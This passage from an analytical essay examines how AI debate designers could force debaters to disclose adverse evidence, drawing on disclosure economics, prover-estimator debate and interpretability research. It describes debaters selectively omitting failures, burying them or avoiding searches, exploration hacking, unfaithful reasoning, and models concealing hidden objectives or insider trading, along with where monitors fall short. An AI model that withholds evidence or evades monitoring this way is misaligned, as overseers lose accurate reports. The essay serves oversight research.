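|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| 10 | 95% | 0.62 | 0.82 |
| 50 | 97% | 0.15 | 0.39 |

Receivers learned about as much when senders chose from ten balls as when they had three (the difference between 0.59 and 0.62 could be due to chance). A moderate amount of choice can even make evidence more informative. With ten balls, a sender with a red urn has three As to show 90% of the time and a sender with a yellow urn 7% of the time, so three As are good evidence of red. With 50 balls, the chances are almost 100% for red and 89% for yellow, so three As are very weak evidence. *An experimental investigation of persuasion through selective disclosure of evidence* (Degan, Li and Xie, 2023) also found that people do not correct enough for selection but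 may sometimes benefit from it.

Receivers became more suspicious when senders had more balls to choose from. When senders could show only one ball, receivers who saw an A put the chance that the urn was red at 82% on average if the sender had drawn only that ball, and at 64% if the sender had picked it from 50. But 50 draws from a yellow urn include at least one A 99.5% of the time, so if all senders had shown their best ball, the right answer would have been almost exactly 50%.

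In the game with 50 balls and three slots, 17% of senders tended to show good balls when the urn was red and bad ones when it was yellow, rather than always showing their best. Farina and colleagues call these senders deception-averse. They earned about 51 points a round, compared with 65 for senders who showed their best balls. They are also part of the reason an ideal receiver could have reached 0.39, when the theory predicted 0.22. Training that rewards an AI debater only for winning would tend to remove this habit, so the judge in an AI debate might get even less useful information than these receivers did.

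### Why a rule to fill every slot does so little

The simplest disclosure rule for this game would require the sender to show exactly *K* balls. With 50 balls and three slots, senders already filled 97% of the slots, so the rule would have changed almost nothing. Similarly, a debater with a 300-word limit will use all 300 words anyway, and it can obey a rule against leaving space blank by describing another pass.

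The rule could matter more where *K* equals *N*, because senders there left about a third of the slots empty. Farina and colleagues simulated its effect in the smallest version of the game, in which the sender sees one ball and may show or withhold it. Without the rule, the simulated correlation was 0.32, close to the 0.31 they had measured. With the rule, it stayed at 0.32 if receivers kept responding to each ball as before, and rose to 0.34 if their average response to each ball became correct.

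The gain is small for two reasons. A single ball is weak evidence, so even an ideal receiver who saw every ball would have reached only 0.44. Some of the silence was also informative, because deception-averse senders sometimes hid a *good* ball when the urn was yellow, and the rule would force them to show it.

AI debaters that care only about winning would not hide good evidence because of scruples, so a mandate might help their judges more than this simulation suggests. Farina and colleagues note that a mandate becomes more attractive when fewer senders are averse to deception. But this applies only when there is room for all the evidence, and a debater with 20 test runs and five slots does not have that room.

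### Show more, show these, or show a count

Rules aimed at the selection of evidence have to change how much evidence the debater may show, who chooses it, or what form it takes. To compare these rules, suppose that half of all software updates fail none of their 20 runs, the other half fail four, and the judge must say which kind the update under debate is.

| What the judge receives | Correct verdicts |
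|---|---|
| 5 runs that the debater chose | 50% |
| 16 runs that the debater chose | 50% |
| 5 runs picked at random | 86% |
| The number of failures and the number of runs | 100% |

The 86% comes from a judge who answers "four failures" after seeing any failure and "no failures" otherwise. This judge is always right about the clean updates and right about 72% of the others.

**Showing more** does not help here until the limit reaches 17, because a debater with four failures can fill up to 16 places with passes. A smaller increase can help when the evidence has more gradations. In the urn game with ten balls, raising the limit from one ball to three increased the correlation from 0.26 to 0.62. Farina and colleagues conclude that showing more always helps the receiver, but their data are less clear for large pools. With 50 balls, raising the limit lowered the correlation from 0.23 to 0.15,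 although that difference could be due to chance.

**Requiring particular items** prevents the debater from choosing what to disclose. *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure* (Fishman and Hagerty, 1990) shows that limiting what an informed party may choose to reveal can make its disclosures more informative. If the designer picks five run numbers at random after the tests are over, the judge gets the 86% in the table.

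*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* studies a related rule, under which a sender who reveals one result must also reveal all the earlier ones. If the four failures fell at random among the 20 runs, a debater under this rule could open with five passes only 28% of the time. The debater could still end the record just before the first failure, so a judge should distrust a very short record. In the paper's example, a professor wants a pay rise from a dean. If the dean can see which tests the professor runs on his research, the professor does best with a lenient test that bad research passes three times in eight. If the professor can secretly run more tests and hide the results, the dean no longer trusts the lenient test, and the professor does best with a stricter one that bad research passes only one time in 16.

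Whoever chooses the items to be disclosed has to know what to ask for. If the designer asks about installation but the update fails only under heavy load, the debater can answer fully and the judge will learn nothing about the failures. Limiting a well-informed party can also waste what it knows. In the urn game, cutting the pool from ten balls to three reduced the amount an ideal receiver could learn, from 0.82 to 0.73.

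Judges may not be more suspicious of a gap just because a form with named boxes makes it obvious. In *Hiding a Flaw?* (Farina and Leccese, 2025), senders got one or two secret numbers from 1 to 5 and could reveal or hide each. Senders with two numbers revealed the bad values (1 and 2) 33.4% of the time, up from 16.5% with one, because they expected receivers to be more suspicious of a missing number when the other was revealed. But receivers were no more suspicious, and in both versions they guessed close to 3, the average, when a number was missing. AI debaters trained on many verdicts could learn that leaving a box blank does little harm to their chances of winning. A designer who uses a form should therefore make every box compulsory rather than rely on the judge to interpret a blank.

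A summary count such as "4 of 20 runs failed" takes only a few words and solves the whole problem in this example. The total is essential because four failures in 20 runs mean something quite different from four in 2,000. Unlike the urn players, who always knew how many balls the sender had seen, a judge usually does not know how many tests a debater ran.

Farina and colleagues compare this kind of remedy to nutrition labels and bond ratings, which also summarize a lot of data and lose some of it. A count of four failures, for example, could be four misaligned buttons or four lost databases. An opponent with the log can supply this detail, so the count works best alongside full disclosure to the opponent.

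Many debates have nothing as easy to count. If two debaters argue about who wrote an anonymous letter, it is not very useful to know that 4 of one debater's 20 sources disagree with it, because one archival document may outweigh the other 19. The designer could instead ask each debater for the single item most damaging to its case, but the debater would then have to judge the importance of evidence against itself, which is also the problem with the prosecutor's duty.

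### Burying the judge

A debater can comply with a broad duty to disclose by burying its failures in a huge log, much as some prosecutors buried evidence that helped the defense. If four of 10,000 entries are failures, a judge who has time to read only 50 entries, chosen at random, has about a 2% chance of seeing any of them.

Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload*, models a firm that must disclose something and shows that it may deliberately overload consumers with information to obscure the part that matters. Disclosure rules that would help people with unlimited attention can then fail to help people with limited attention. She argues that there is a case for regulating the format of disclosures as well as their content.

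However, length alone does not prove bad faith. According to *Strategic complexity in disclosure*, company managers sometimes make their reports more complex to give investors more precise information, and sometimes to keep investors from understanding them. A judge who punished every long disclosure would also punish debaters trying to be thorough.

In AI debate, the opponent can sort through the disclosed material for the judge. This is a real advantage over consumer protection, where nobody reads the small print on the buyer's behalf. An AI opponent can search a log of 10,000 entries for the word "failed" almost instantly, and it has a reason to tell the judge what it finds because doing so helps it win. The judge therefore doesn't need to be able to read the whole log.

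The reply is weaker when the failures aren't labelled. A slow memory leak might appear only as a gradual drift across thousands of entries all marked "passed", and the opponent would need to know what to look for. It would also need enough time to look, so a deadline for disclosure matters as much as the duty to disclose.

The opponent can add to the confusion, too. Persson finds that firms competing for consumers' attention can leave them knowing less. Her firms are not competing for a single verdict, but a debater with a bad case may also benefit from a confused judge. If the judge would end up 20% confident in its side after a clear debate and 50% confident after a confusing one, the debater has an incentive to confuse the judge. Its opponent has the opposite incentive, but a short transcript full of disputed detail is hard to clarify.

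Giving the judge only a short statement in a fixed format would limit the damage, but Persson warns that even an easy format can fail if a firm makes the product itself more complicated. Similarly, a debater could design tests with so many conditions that nobody can say simply whether the update passed. To prevent this, the debate's designer would have to define a pass before the debaters run any tests.

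### Would debaters stop looking?

All of these rules assume that the adverse evidence exists. But a debater that must disclose bad news may prefer not to find any.

Suppose a search costs a debater 10, and good and bad news are equally likely. Good news raises its payoff by 30 once the judge hears it, and bad news lowers it by 30. If the debater can hide bad news and the judge suspects nothing, its average gain from searching is

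$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(0) - 10 = 5$$

If it must show whatever it finds, the average gain is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(30) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-30) - 10 = -10$$

so it does not search. Suppose the judge starts at 50%, either kind of news would settle the question, and the judge tosses a coin when there is no news. Verdicts are then right 75% of the time when the debater may hide bad news and 50% of the time when it must show it. The rule makes verdicts worse even though the debater obeys it perfectly.

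The problem would remain even if searching reduced the debater's payoff by 1 instead of 10. A debater that could hide bad news would gain 14 on average by searching, and one that had to show it would still lose 1.

The judge need not be unsuspecting either. In *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, Matthews and Postlewaite (1985) found what they call a paradox, that a seller will test and disclose if disclosure is voluntary but may not if it is mandatory. The same can happen in our example. If disclosure is voluntary and a sceptical judge assumes that silence hides bad news, a debater that never searched looks as bad as one that searched and failed.

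| Rule and judge | Average payoff from searching | Payoff from not searching |
|---|---|---|
| Debater may hide bad news, judge suspects nothing | 5 | 0 |
| Debater may hide bad news, judge treats silence as bad news | −10 | −30 |
| Debater must show bad news, judge believes it obeys | −10 | 0 |

With a sceptical judge and no mandate, the debater searches to avoid the −30, and the judge learns the truth through unraveling. Under the mandate, anyone who finds bad news must show it, so the judge infers that a silent debater has not looked, and has no reason to hold that against it. Matthews and Postlewaite's sellers can test for free. If searching were free in this example, a debater under the mandate would be indifferent between searching and not searching, and any cost would stop it searching.

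Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, study a case between these extremes, in which testing costs some firms more than others. As in Dye's model, consumers cannot tell whether a silent firm found a danger or never tested, so firms can profit from hiding bad results. Firms therefore test more when disclosure is voluntary than when it is mandatory. They hide the bad results, but the extra testing also produces more good results, which they publish. Polinsky and Shavell find that either rule can be better for society, depending on whether the extra good news is worth more than the bad news that consumers never hear.

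Garoupa and Rizzolli (2011) make the same argument about criminal trials in *The Brady Rule May Hurt the Innocent*. They argue that prosecutors who must hand over exculpatory evidence might not look for it, which under certain conditions would harm innocent defendants. Like the papers on sellers, this is a theoretical result, and it does not establish how often prosecutors avoid looking.

### Why sellers may be different from debaters

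Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, is more favourable to mandates. He separates information that can raise the value of the thing for sale from mere foreknowledge, which only lets one party get a better deal. In his model, voluntary disclosure leads to too much searching, and requiring sellers to disclose is socially desirable. In the example above, the debater that hides bad news gains 5 from a search that costs 10. If the search could not improve anything, it would be wasteful, because that gain would come entirely at someone else's expense.

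A seller who must disclose still has a good reason to search when the information is useful, because buyers will pay more for a house if they know what they can safely build on it. A debater lacks this reason because it is rewarded for winning and gets no share of the value that a more accurate verdict has for the judge and others who rely on it. In this respect it is closer to Shavell's buyers, who may not search at all unless they can keep silent about what they find. If a buyer pays for a survey, finds minerals under a field and must tell the owner, the owner will raise the price and the buyer will lose the profit.

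Shavell's result for sellers also depends on the two sides starting out equally informed. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* (Bar-Gill and Porat, 2017) drops this assumption. Its example is a homeowner who suspects that there is water under the foundations and could hire a surveyor to find out. If owners must disclose survey results, one with strong suspicions may skip the survey to look like an ordinary owner who never had one done. The houses left unsurveyed for this reason are often the ones that most need a survey. A debater that suspects an update fails under heavy load could likewise skip just the load test and truthfully report that it knows of no failures.

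Bar-Gill and Porat also consider a rule that requires disclosure only after the parties have signed the contract. This encourages more investigation than ordinary mandatory disclosure but less than voluntary disclosure. In AI debate, a designer could let debaters argue selectively and collect their logs after the verdict. Someone deciding whether to install the update would learn about the failures in time. But if the verdict had already been used as a training reward, it would have reinforced the debater's omission of them.

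### The opponent as a reason to keep searching

These models mostly leave out the opponent. In AI debate, one debater's refusal to look does not stop its rival from looking.

A reward proportional to the judge's confidence gives neither debater a reason to spend resources on a search whose result it must show, but a winner-takes-all reward can. Suppose a win is worth 100, the judge thinks the update is 60% likely to be unsafe and will rule that way, and a search that would settle the question uses resources worth 10. The debater arguing "safe" will lose unless it searches. Searching gives it a 40% chance of winning, for an average gain of 30 after subtracting the resources used. The debater arguing "unsafe" would lose 50 on average by searching, because it is already winning.

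Under a winner-takes-all reward, the debater that is behind may keep searching for evidence even if it must disclose what it finds, but only if it can run the test. If the log and the testing equipment belong to the debater that is ahead, the disclosure duty prevents the only search that could have happened.

### Requiring the search as well

A designer could try to close this gap with a duty to search. This goes further than the prosecutor's duty to inquire, which covers only what other members of the team already know. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be clearly desirable if the government could perfectly control how much firms investigate. In their examples, real rules fall far short of that. US rules require bicycle manufacturers to test brakes for a rider of 150 pounds, but not for a heavier rider, and don't require them to test how long the brake cables last.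 Mattress manufacturers must test whether a mattress resists a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether its smoke is toxic.

A vague duty would be easy to satisfy with a weak test. If an update fails one run in five, a debater told only to "test the update" could do a single run, which would pass 80% of the time. If the rule required 20 runs, they would all pass only about 1% of the time. The debater would also choose what kind of test to run. *Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2018) finds that when sellers choose what information to produce, simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate the market, and that a planner could improve matters by raising the standard for a pass.

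It would be better to let the opponent choose some of the tests. It has a strong incentive to pick the ones most likely to fail, including any that the other debater seems to be avoiding. It might also pick very expensive tests to exhaust the other debater's budget, so the designer would have to cap the total cost or pay for the tests separately. A neutral program could then run the tests and send the results to both debaters, so neither would get to decide whether to look.

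Designers of AI debate are better placed than most regulators to require testing. Polinsky and Shavell leave regulation of testing out of their model partly because the state may not know what testing costs each firm. A designer who supplies the debaters' computing power knows how much of it testing uses, and can set some aside for adverse tests. Testing would still use a lot of computing power over the many thousands of debates in a training run, so the designer might have to run the full set of tests in only a random sample of them.

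A duty to disclose adverse evidence is better suited to testing software than to argument. A designer can specify 20 test runs and count them. But much of the adverse information in a debate would come from a debater carefully examining its own case for flaws, and nobody can measure how hard it tried.

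## What does an AI system know, and can a judge look inside it?

A duty to disclose the adverse information a debater "has" is clear enough when the debater has a log of 20 test runs. But a language model can also answer questions about things that aren't in any file it was given, because training has stored a lot of information in its weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. It could work out still more with more time to think.

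### Four things a debater might have

Rule 34 of the US civil rules covers documents and data in a party's "possession, custody, or control". Courts usually take "control" to include documents the party has a legal right to get from someone else, such as its accountant. Applied to AI debate, the phrase would cover only part of what a debater has.

The log of test runs is the easy case because it is a file. The rule would cover it even if a helper model stored it, provided the debater could get it on request. The rule on imputed knowledge in *Kyles* leads to the same result.

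A model's context is the text it is working from: the question, the transcript so far, the output of its tools and any notes or reasoning it has written. This is recorded text too, so the rule would cover it, except for anything protected by the exception for working papers. But many AI agents delete or summarise old text when the context fills up, so evidence of a failure that the model read earlier may be gone before the debate starts. The designer would have to save the context as it grows.

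Facts the model would recall if asked are a harder case. Suppose that in training it read a bug report about a library the update uses, and no file in its workspace mentions the bug. The fact is somewhere in the weights, but nobody can look it up there. Rule 34 covers data in any medium, if necessary "after translation by the responding party into a reasonably usable form". The weights might count under that wording if anyone knew how to translate them. In practice, lawyers find out what people remember by asking them. Rule 33 requires a party to answer written questions with the information available to it, and a witness at a deposition must answer aloud.

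The debater might also be able to reach a damaging conclusion with more computation, such as finding a memory leak by reading the code for another hour. It does not yet possess that conclusion, and courts do not generally make a party create a new document to satisfy a request. A duty to disclose such conclusions would be a duty to search, and because a model can always compute for longer, the designer would have to set a limit on the search.

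| What the debater has | Example | Within "possession, custody, or control"? |
|---|---|---|
| Files and tool results | The log of 20 runs | Yes |
| Text in its context | A note that four runs failed | Yes, unless protected as a working paper |
| Facts it would recall if asked | A bug report it read in training | Not in practice, though questions could reach it |
| Conclusions it could reach | A leak it would find in another hour | No |

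When both debaters are copies of one model, most of the information that only one side has is in files and contexts, which a designer can copy without looking inside the model.

### What counts as knowing

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give a mathematical version of "would recall if asked". Roughly, an AI system knows the answer to a problem if some strategy available to it would correctly answer both the problem and every smaller question it breaks down into. This definition suits a disclosure duty because a debater that could answer correctly still knows the answer when it lies. But an outsider cannot easily apply it, because "I know of no bugs" looks the same whether the debater never read the bug report or is hiding it.

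The wording of the question also matters. A model might not mention the bug when asked to list every problem with the update, but describe it immediately when asked about that particular library. A fair rule would have to specify which questions count as tests of what a model knows, or it would punish debaters for failing to think of things.

In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways to know something, reasoning step by step and learning patterns from data. A model that has seen thousands of faulty updates may recognise that a new one is probably faulty without being able to point to a fault. If the model is arguing that the update is safe, this hunch is adverse information, because learning of it would make a judge less confident. But the hunch is not in any document, and the model may have no evidence for it that a judge could check.

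### Flaws that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano reported in 2020 that a dishonest debater can often build an obfuscated argument. Neither debater can find the flaw in such an argument, so a duty to disclose flaws could not expose it.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. Standard tests quickly show that it is not prime, but nobody knows an efficient way to find its factors. Suppose the dishonest debater claims that the number has no prime factors. It picks some number *X* and argues that there is no factor below *X* and no factor above *X*. The honest debater knows that one of these claims must be false, but can't tell which without knowing roughly where the factors are. If the honest debater guesses, the dishonest one can split the chosen range in two and repeat the argument.

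The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint, saying that the honest debater's proof contains an error but that it can't find the error. The judge then sees two long arguments, each of which the opposing debater says is probably flawed. If one step in a 1,000-step argument is wrong and the judge checks 20 steps at random, the judge has only a 2% chance of finding the error.

Barnes and Christiano do not think this example would defeat a real debate, because the honest debater could explain that errors in its own proof would be much easier to find. They were more worried about the physics problems they had been using with human debaters. As far as they could tell, for every one of them a dishonest debater could construct an obfuscated argument that a judge could not distinguish from an honest one. The debater keeps adding plausible claims that are probably true if the answer is right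 and about 50% likely if it is wrong. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is less than 0.1%. The debater can therefore be almost sure that its argument contains a false claim without knowing which one.

Honest arguments were not much easier to judge. Barnes and Christiano partly wrote out two of them, and less than half of each argument took about 30 steps. The debaters disagreed at most about whether a final step was roughly 100% or 96% certain, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater. An expert can be justifiably sure of an answer for reasons that do not break down into steps a layperson could check.

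Irving has since said that later experiments on scalable oversight were too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, so it is not very reassuring that recent results show none.

A debater can't disclose the location of a flaw it can't find. But in the RSA example, the dishonest debater knows that its conclusion is false, and that is adverse information. A rule could require each debater to state how confident it is in its answer. An honest reply would settle the debate, but a debater whose only goal is to win would not give one, and there is no log to check the reply against.

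### What prover-estimator debate does about them

Brown-Cohen and colleagues deal with obfuscated arguments by changing who loses when nobody can find the flaw. One debater, the prover, breaks its claim down into subclaims. The other, the estimator, only estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover must then say whether an estimate is too high or too low, and choose one subclaim to break down further. This continues until the remaining claim is simple enough for a human to judge.

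The prover gets an initial score that depends on how much the estimator agrees with its answer. It then gains points only by correctly identifying the direction of the estimator's errors, with more points for larger errors. If neither debater can find a flaw, the estimator wins.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 90% chance of being true and the overall argument a 0% chance, because one subclaim must be false. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimator is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats this one level down, the error is at most 1 point, so the prover gains almost nothing from the obfuscated argument.

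The difficulty is that an honest prover with ten true subclaims might get the same estimates. Brown-Cohen and colleagues can guarantee that it wins only if its argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims create only modest doubt about the conclusion. If each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, then

$$P(\text{the conclusion changes}) \le \rho\,\varepsilon$$

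where a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug find it effective, when two-thirds of them do. Overturning the majority means reversing a quarter of the favourable studies. If someone picks that quarter at random, each favourable study has a 25% chance of reversal and the conclusion is certain to change, so ρ is 4. For a chain of ten steps that all have to be right, ρ is 10, because a 10% chance of error at each step can be enough to make the conclusion certainly false.

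An honest prover is guaranteed an average score of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on a scale from −1 to 1, where *d* is the depth of the breakdown. At a depth of three, this minimum is 1/256 for the drug example and 1/10,000 for the ten-step chain. A margin that small might be hard to detect in training when human verdicts are noisy.

If an honest prover can't find a stable argument, the protocol rejects its claim even though it is true. This is safer than accepting a false claim, but Buhl and colleagues point out that the method would not be very useful if this happened on a large share of the questions people care about. The computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with the number of subclaims at each level, so that number has to stay small. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in how an earlier version defined stability.

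The theorem assumes that both debaters have the same input, so it does not cover a log that only one of them has seen. The change in the burden could still help in that case. If the prover shows five passing runs, the estimator can assign a low probability to the claim that the other 15 passed, and the prover will have to produce them. This works much like a sceptical judge, and it puts an honest debater that ran only five tests at the same disadvantage.

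A debater might not raise a good point even if it would gain by doing so. Buhl and colleagues describe exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies in training so that training cannot reinforce them. Their example is a debater that withholds good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. To test for this, they propose training the opponent further while keeping the debater fixed. If the debater's reward does not fall much, that is some evidence that it was not holding back. They do not know how to get a firm guarantee, and strongly expect that it will require new ways of looking inside models.

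### The problem of eliciting latent knowledge

Barnes and Christiano wanted a method for learning anything a model knows. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), by Christiano, Cotra and Xu at the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, presents this goal as a research problem, using the example of a diamond in a vault. An AI system runs the vault and predicts what its camera will show. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The system's predictions may depend on knowing that the diamond is gone, while the people watching the screen see nothing wrong.

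The owners could train a second part of the system, a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and reward it for correct answers in cases they can check. But two different reporters would do equally well in those cases, one that translates what the system knows and one that predicts what a human would conclude from the video. They give different answers only when the humans are fooled, and the owners have no correct answers to train on for those cases.

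A reporter trained to answer "Did this debater leave out adverse evidence?" would have the same problem. If people wrote the training answers after reading transcripts and files, the reporter might learn to output "no" whenever a person would have found no omission.

There is some evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal more than its answers do. Mallen and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models*, trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the question. They then tested how well probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, could tell true statements from false ones when the model itself was giving wrong answers. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between the model's truthful and untruthful performance, and 75% on questions harder than those used to train the probe.

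Those results are good, but the drop on harder questions is a reason for caution. The researchers also chose the errors themselves and knew all the right answers. A debater that learned to hide evidence over long training might represent what it knows quite differently.

### Reading the debater's written reasoning

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer. If a debater writes "four runs failed, so I will show five that passed" in its reasoning, a monitor, possibly another AI model, can catch the omission without special tools. The monitor could report only the missing evidence and keep the debater's strategy from the opponent, as a court can review privileged papers in private.

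A model's reasoning may not mention what influenced its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

Those models are almost two years old, but newer ones are not necessarily easier to read. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Training can also teach a model to leave things out of its written reasoning, as Google found in 2026 when a penalty accidentally applied to the reasoning.

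Omission is particularly hard for this kind of monitoring to catch. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when a model's reasoning is the main clue that something has gone wrong. A debater that shows five genuine passes does nothing visibly suspicious, so unless the monitor has the log, the debater's reasoning may be the only clue that it left anything out.

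### Training a debater to report its own omissions

Another approach is to ask the debater afterwards and train it to answer honestly. Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, tried this at OpenAI with a version of GPT-5. After each answer, the model wrote a second message saying whether it had followed its instructions. It received a separate reward based only on how honest this message was, so admitting a fault did not reduce the reward for the answer.

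In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model misbehaved and failed to confess in an average of 4.4% of cases. That is a percentage of all cases, including those where the model behaved well, so the share of misbehaviour that went unconfessed was higher.

Models trained to admit small faults may also admit larger ones. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to admit factual mistakes when asked. They then gave the models a hidden goal to pursue alongside an ordinary task and questioned them about it. Questioning detected the hidden goals with a score of 0.98 out of 1 on a measure that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms. Models without the training lied, and the score was 0.

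A debater could write a confession of this kind after each debate, listing the adverse evidence it had left out. But the designer would presumably want to use the confession to correct the verdict. The debater would then lose its win by confessing, and the two rewards would no longer be separate. The designer could avoid this by using confessions only to measure how often debaters omit evidence, which would be valuable but would not correct the wrong verdicts.

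A debater also has to be able to notice what it did. Work from October 2025, listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread*, found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states. The researchers inserted a concept into a model's internal activity and asked if it noticed anything unusual. Even the best models noticed only about 20% of the time. A debater that picked its five runs deliberately might report this accurately, but one that had learned in training to pass over failures might not know that it does so.

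### Looking at internal activity

Probes do not require the debater to confess. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2025) trained probes to distinguish honest from deceptive responses by Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In one test, the model had traded shares on inside information and hid this from its manager. When set to wrongly flag 1% of ordinary conversations, the probe caught between 95% and 99% of the deceptive responses. The researchers still concluded that the probes were not good enough to be a robust defence.

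It is unclear how well such a probe would detect selection, because a debater that describes five real passes while leaving out its failures is making only true statements. If it denied having any failures, it would be lying, and its internal activity might resemble its activity during other lies. A designer would want to train and test the probe on selection itself, using debaters that hid failures and honest debaters that had none.

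Tools that turn internal activity into text could be more informative, because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one at Anthropic from two copies of the model under study, described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The first copy turns some of the model's internal activity into a written description. The second produces a reconstruction of the activity from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the reconstruction is close to the original, which encourages descriptions that contain a lot of information about the activity.

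Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this tool to examine it. They found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and they supported these findings with other methods. Unstated beliefs like these are very close to what a judge would want to find in a debater.

However, a description of the model's thoughts could contain a false detail as long as the second copy could still reconstruct the activity from it, because training does not directly reward descriptions for being readable or faithful. If a description read "the debater is avoiding the failed runs", the judge should look for failed runs before treating it as proof.

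Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe an improved version of a different method, which reads the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. The new version more reliably found intermediate facts the model had used in its reasoning, though Anthropic presents the work as preliminary.

### Models trained to hold a secret

Researchers can test inspection methods by giving a model a secret and asking other people to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to avoid revealing this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only talk to the model and did not find it.

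A judge who sees only the debate transcript has even less access than the losing team, which could ask its own questions. To look for hidden evidence, a judge needs help from whoever controls the model.

Cywiński and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, trained models to use a piece of information while denying that they had it. One kind of model, for example, adapted its answers to the user's sex but denied knowing it. One of the most effective ways to reveal the secret was to write the first few words of the model's reply and let it continue. Simple methods like this, which require no analysis of the model's internal activity, are therefore worth trying before complicated ones.

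Newer tools have made such investigations easier to automate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave AI investigators a deliberately misaligned model to examine. The investigators did better with the tool that turns the model's activity into text, and could succeed even without the model's training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's audits can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly.

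All of these tests are probably easier than finding an omission in a debate. The researchers had implanted one specific secret or bad habit, and the investigators usually knew there was something to find. A debater trained to win might instead have a general tendency to leave out whatever hurts its case, and what it leaves out would differ in every debate.

### How much a clean inspection is worth

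In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that Anthropic's interpretability tools were not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, although the company uses some of them in its monitoring. The team had shifted from trying to explain neural networks completely to work that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Smith had described a similar change at Google DeepMind in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

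The outlook for monitoring in general is not encouraging either. In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 interviews with experts to assess how oversight of AI systems was likely to change. AISI has since tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than expected. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) adds that researchers still poorly understand how well many monitoring techniques work.

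This uncertainty matters much more when an inspection finds nothing than when it flags a debater. Suppose a judge thinks there is a 30% chance that a debater is withholding evidence, and the inspection wrongly flags 1% of honest debaters.

| Share of withholding debaters the inspection catches | Chance of withholding after a flag | Chance of withholding after a clean result |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 98% | 2% |
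| 60% | 96% | 15% |
| 20% | 90% | 26% |

A flag is strong evidence in every row. A clean result is reassuring only if the inspection catches nearly everyone, and a designer would have trouble showing that for real debaters, because nobody counts the omissions it missed. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, takes a similar view of the field as a whole. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes him as saying that he is optimistic about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment, but that failing to do so "tells us little".

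Flags become less reliable when withholding is rare. If 1% of debaters withhold evidence, and an inspection catches 95% of them but also wrongly flags about 1% of honest debaters, then about half of the flags will fall on honest debaters. It would be unfair to decide a debate on a flag alone. The designer could instead use a flag as a reason to search the debater's files and saved context, where it would be much easier to prove that a test log was withheld.

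## Can records, sampling and planted evidence reveal what was withheld?

A search of a debater's files is useful only if the files are complete. In a lawsuit, the party under suspicion usually keeps the records. Cen and colleagues list logs, data and AI models among the things companies control and claimants struggle to get, and a company may replace a model before anyone can examine it. The designer of an AI debate is in a much better position, because a debater can open files, search for documents and run tests only through software that the designer controls. This software can save every request and result.

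### What an activity record catches

In the software example, an activity record would list all 20 test runs, including any that a helper model ran through the same software. A program could compare the record with the five runs the debater showed and pass the four failures to the judge. This wouldn't require the debater to admit the failures or anyone to understand its internal workings.

A record can also show how someone built a case. After an explosion in Houston killed three people in 2020, the manufacturer 3M hired an expert witness to defend it in court. Koebler (2026) reports that the expert used ChatGPT to write significant parts of his report and later made his prompts public. In one prompt, he asked for a report that would "show how 3M is 0% at fault". It would have been hard to prove from the finished report alone that he started with the conclusion.

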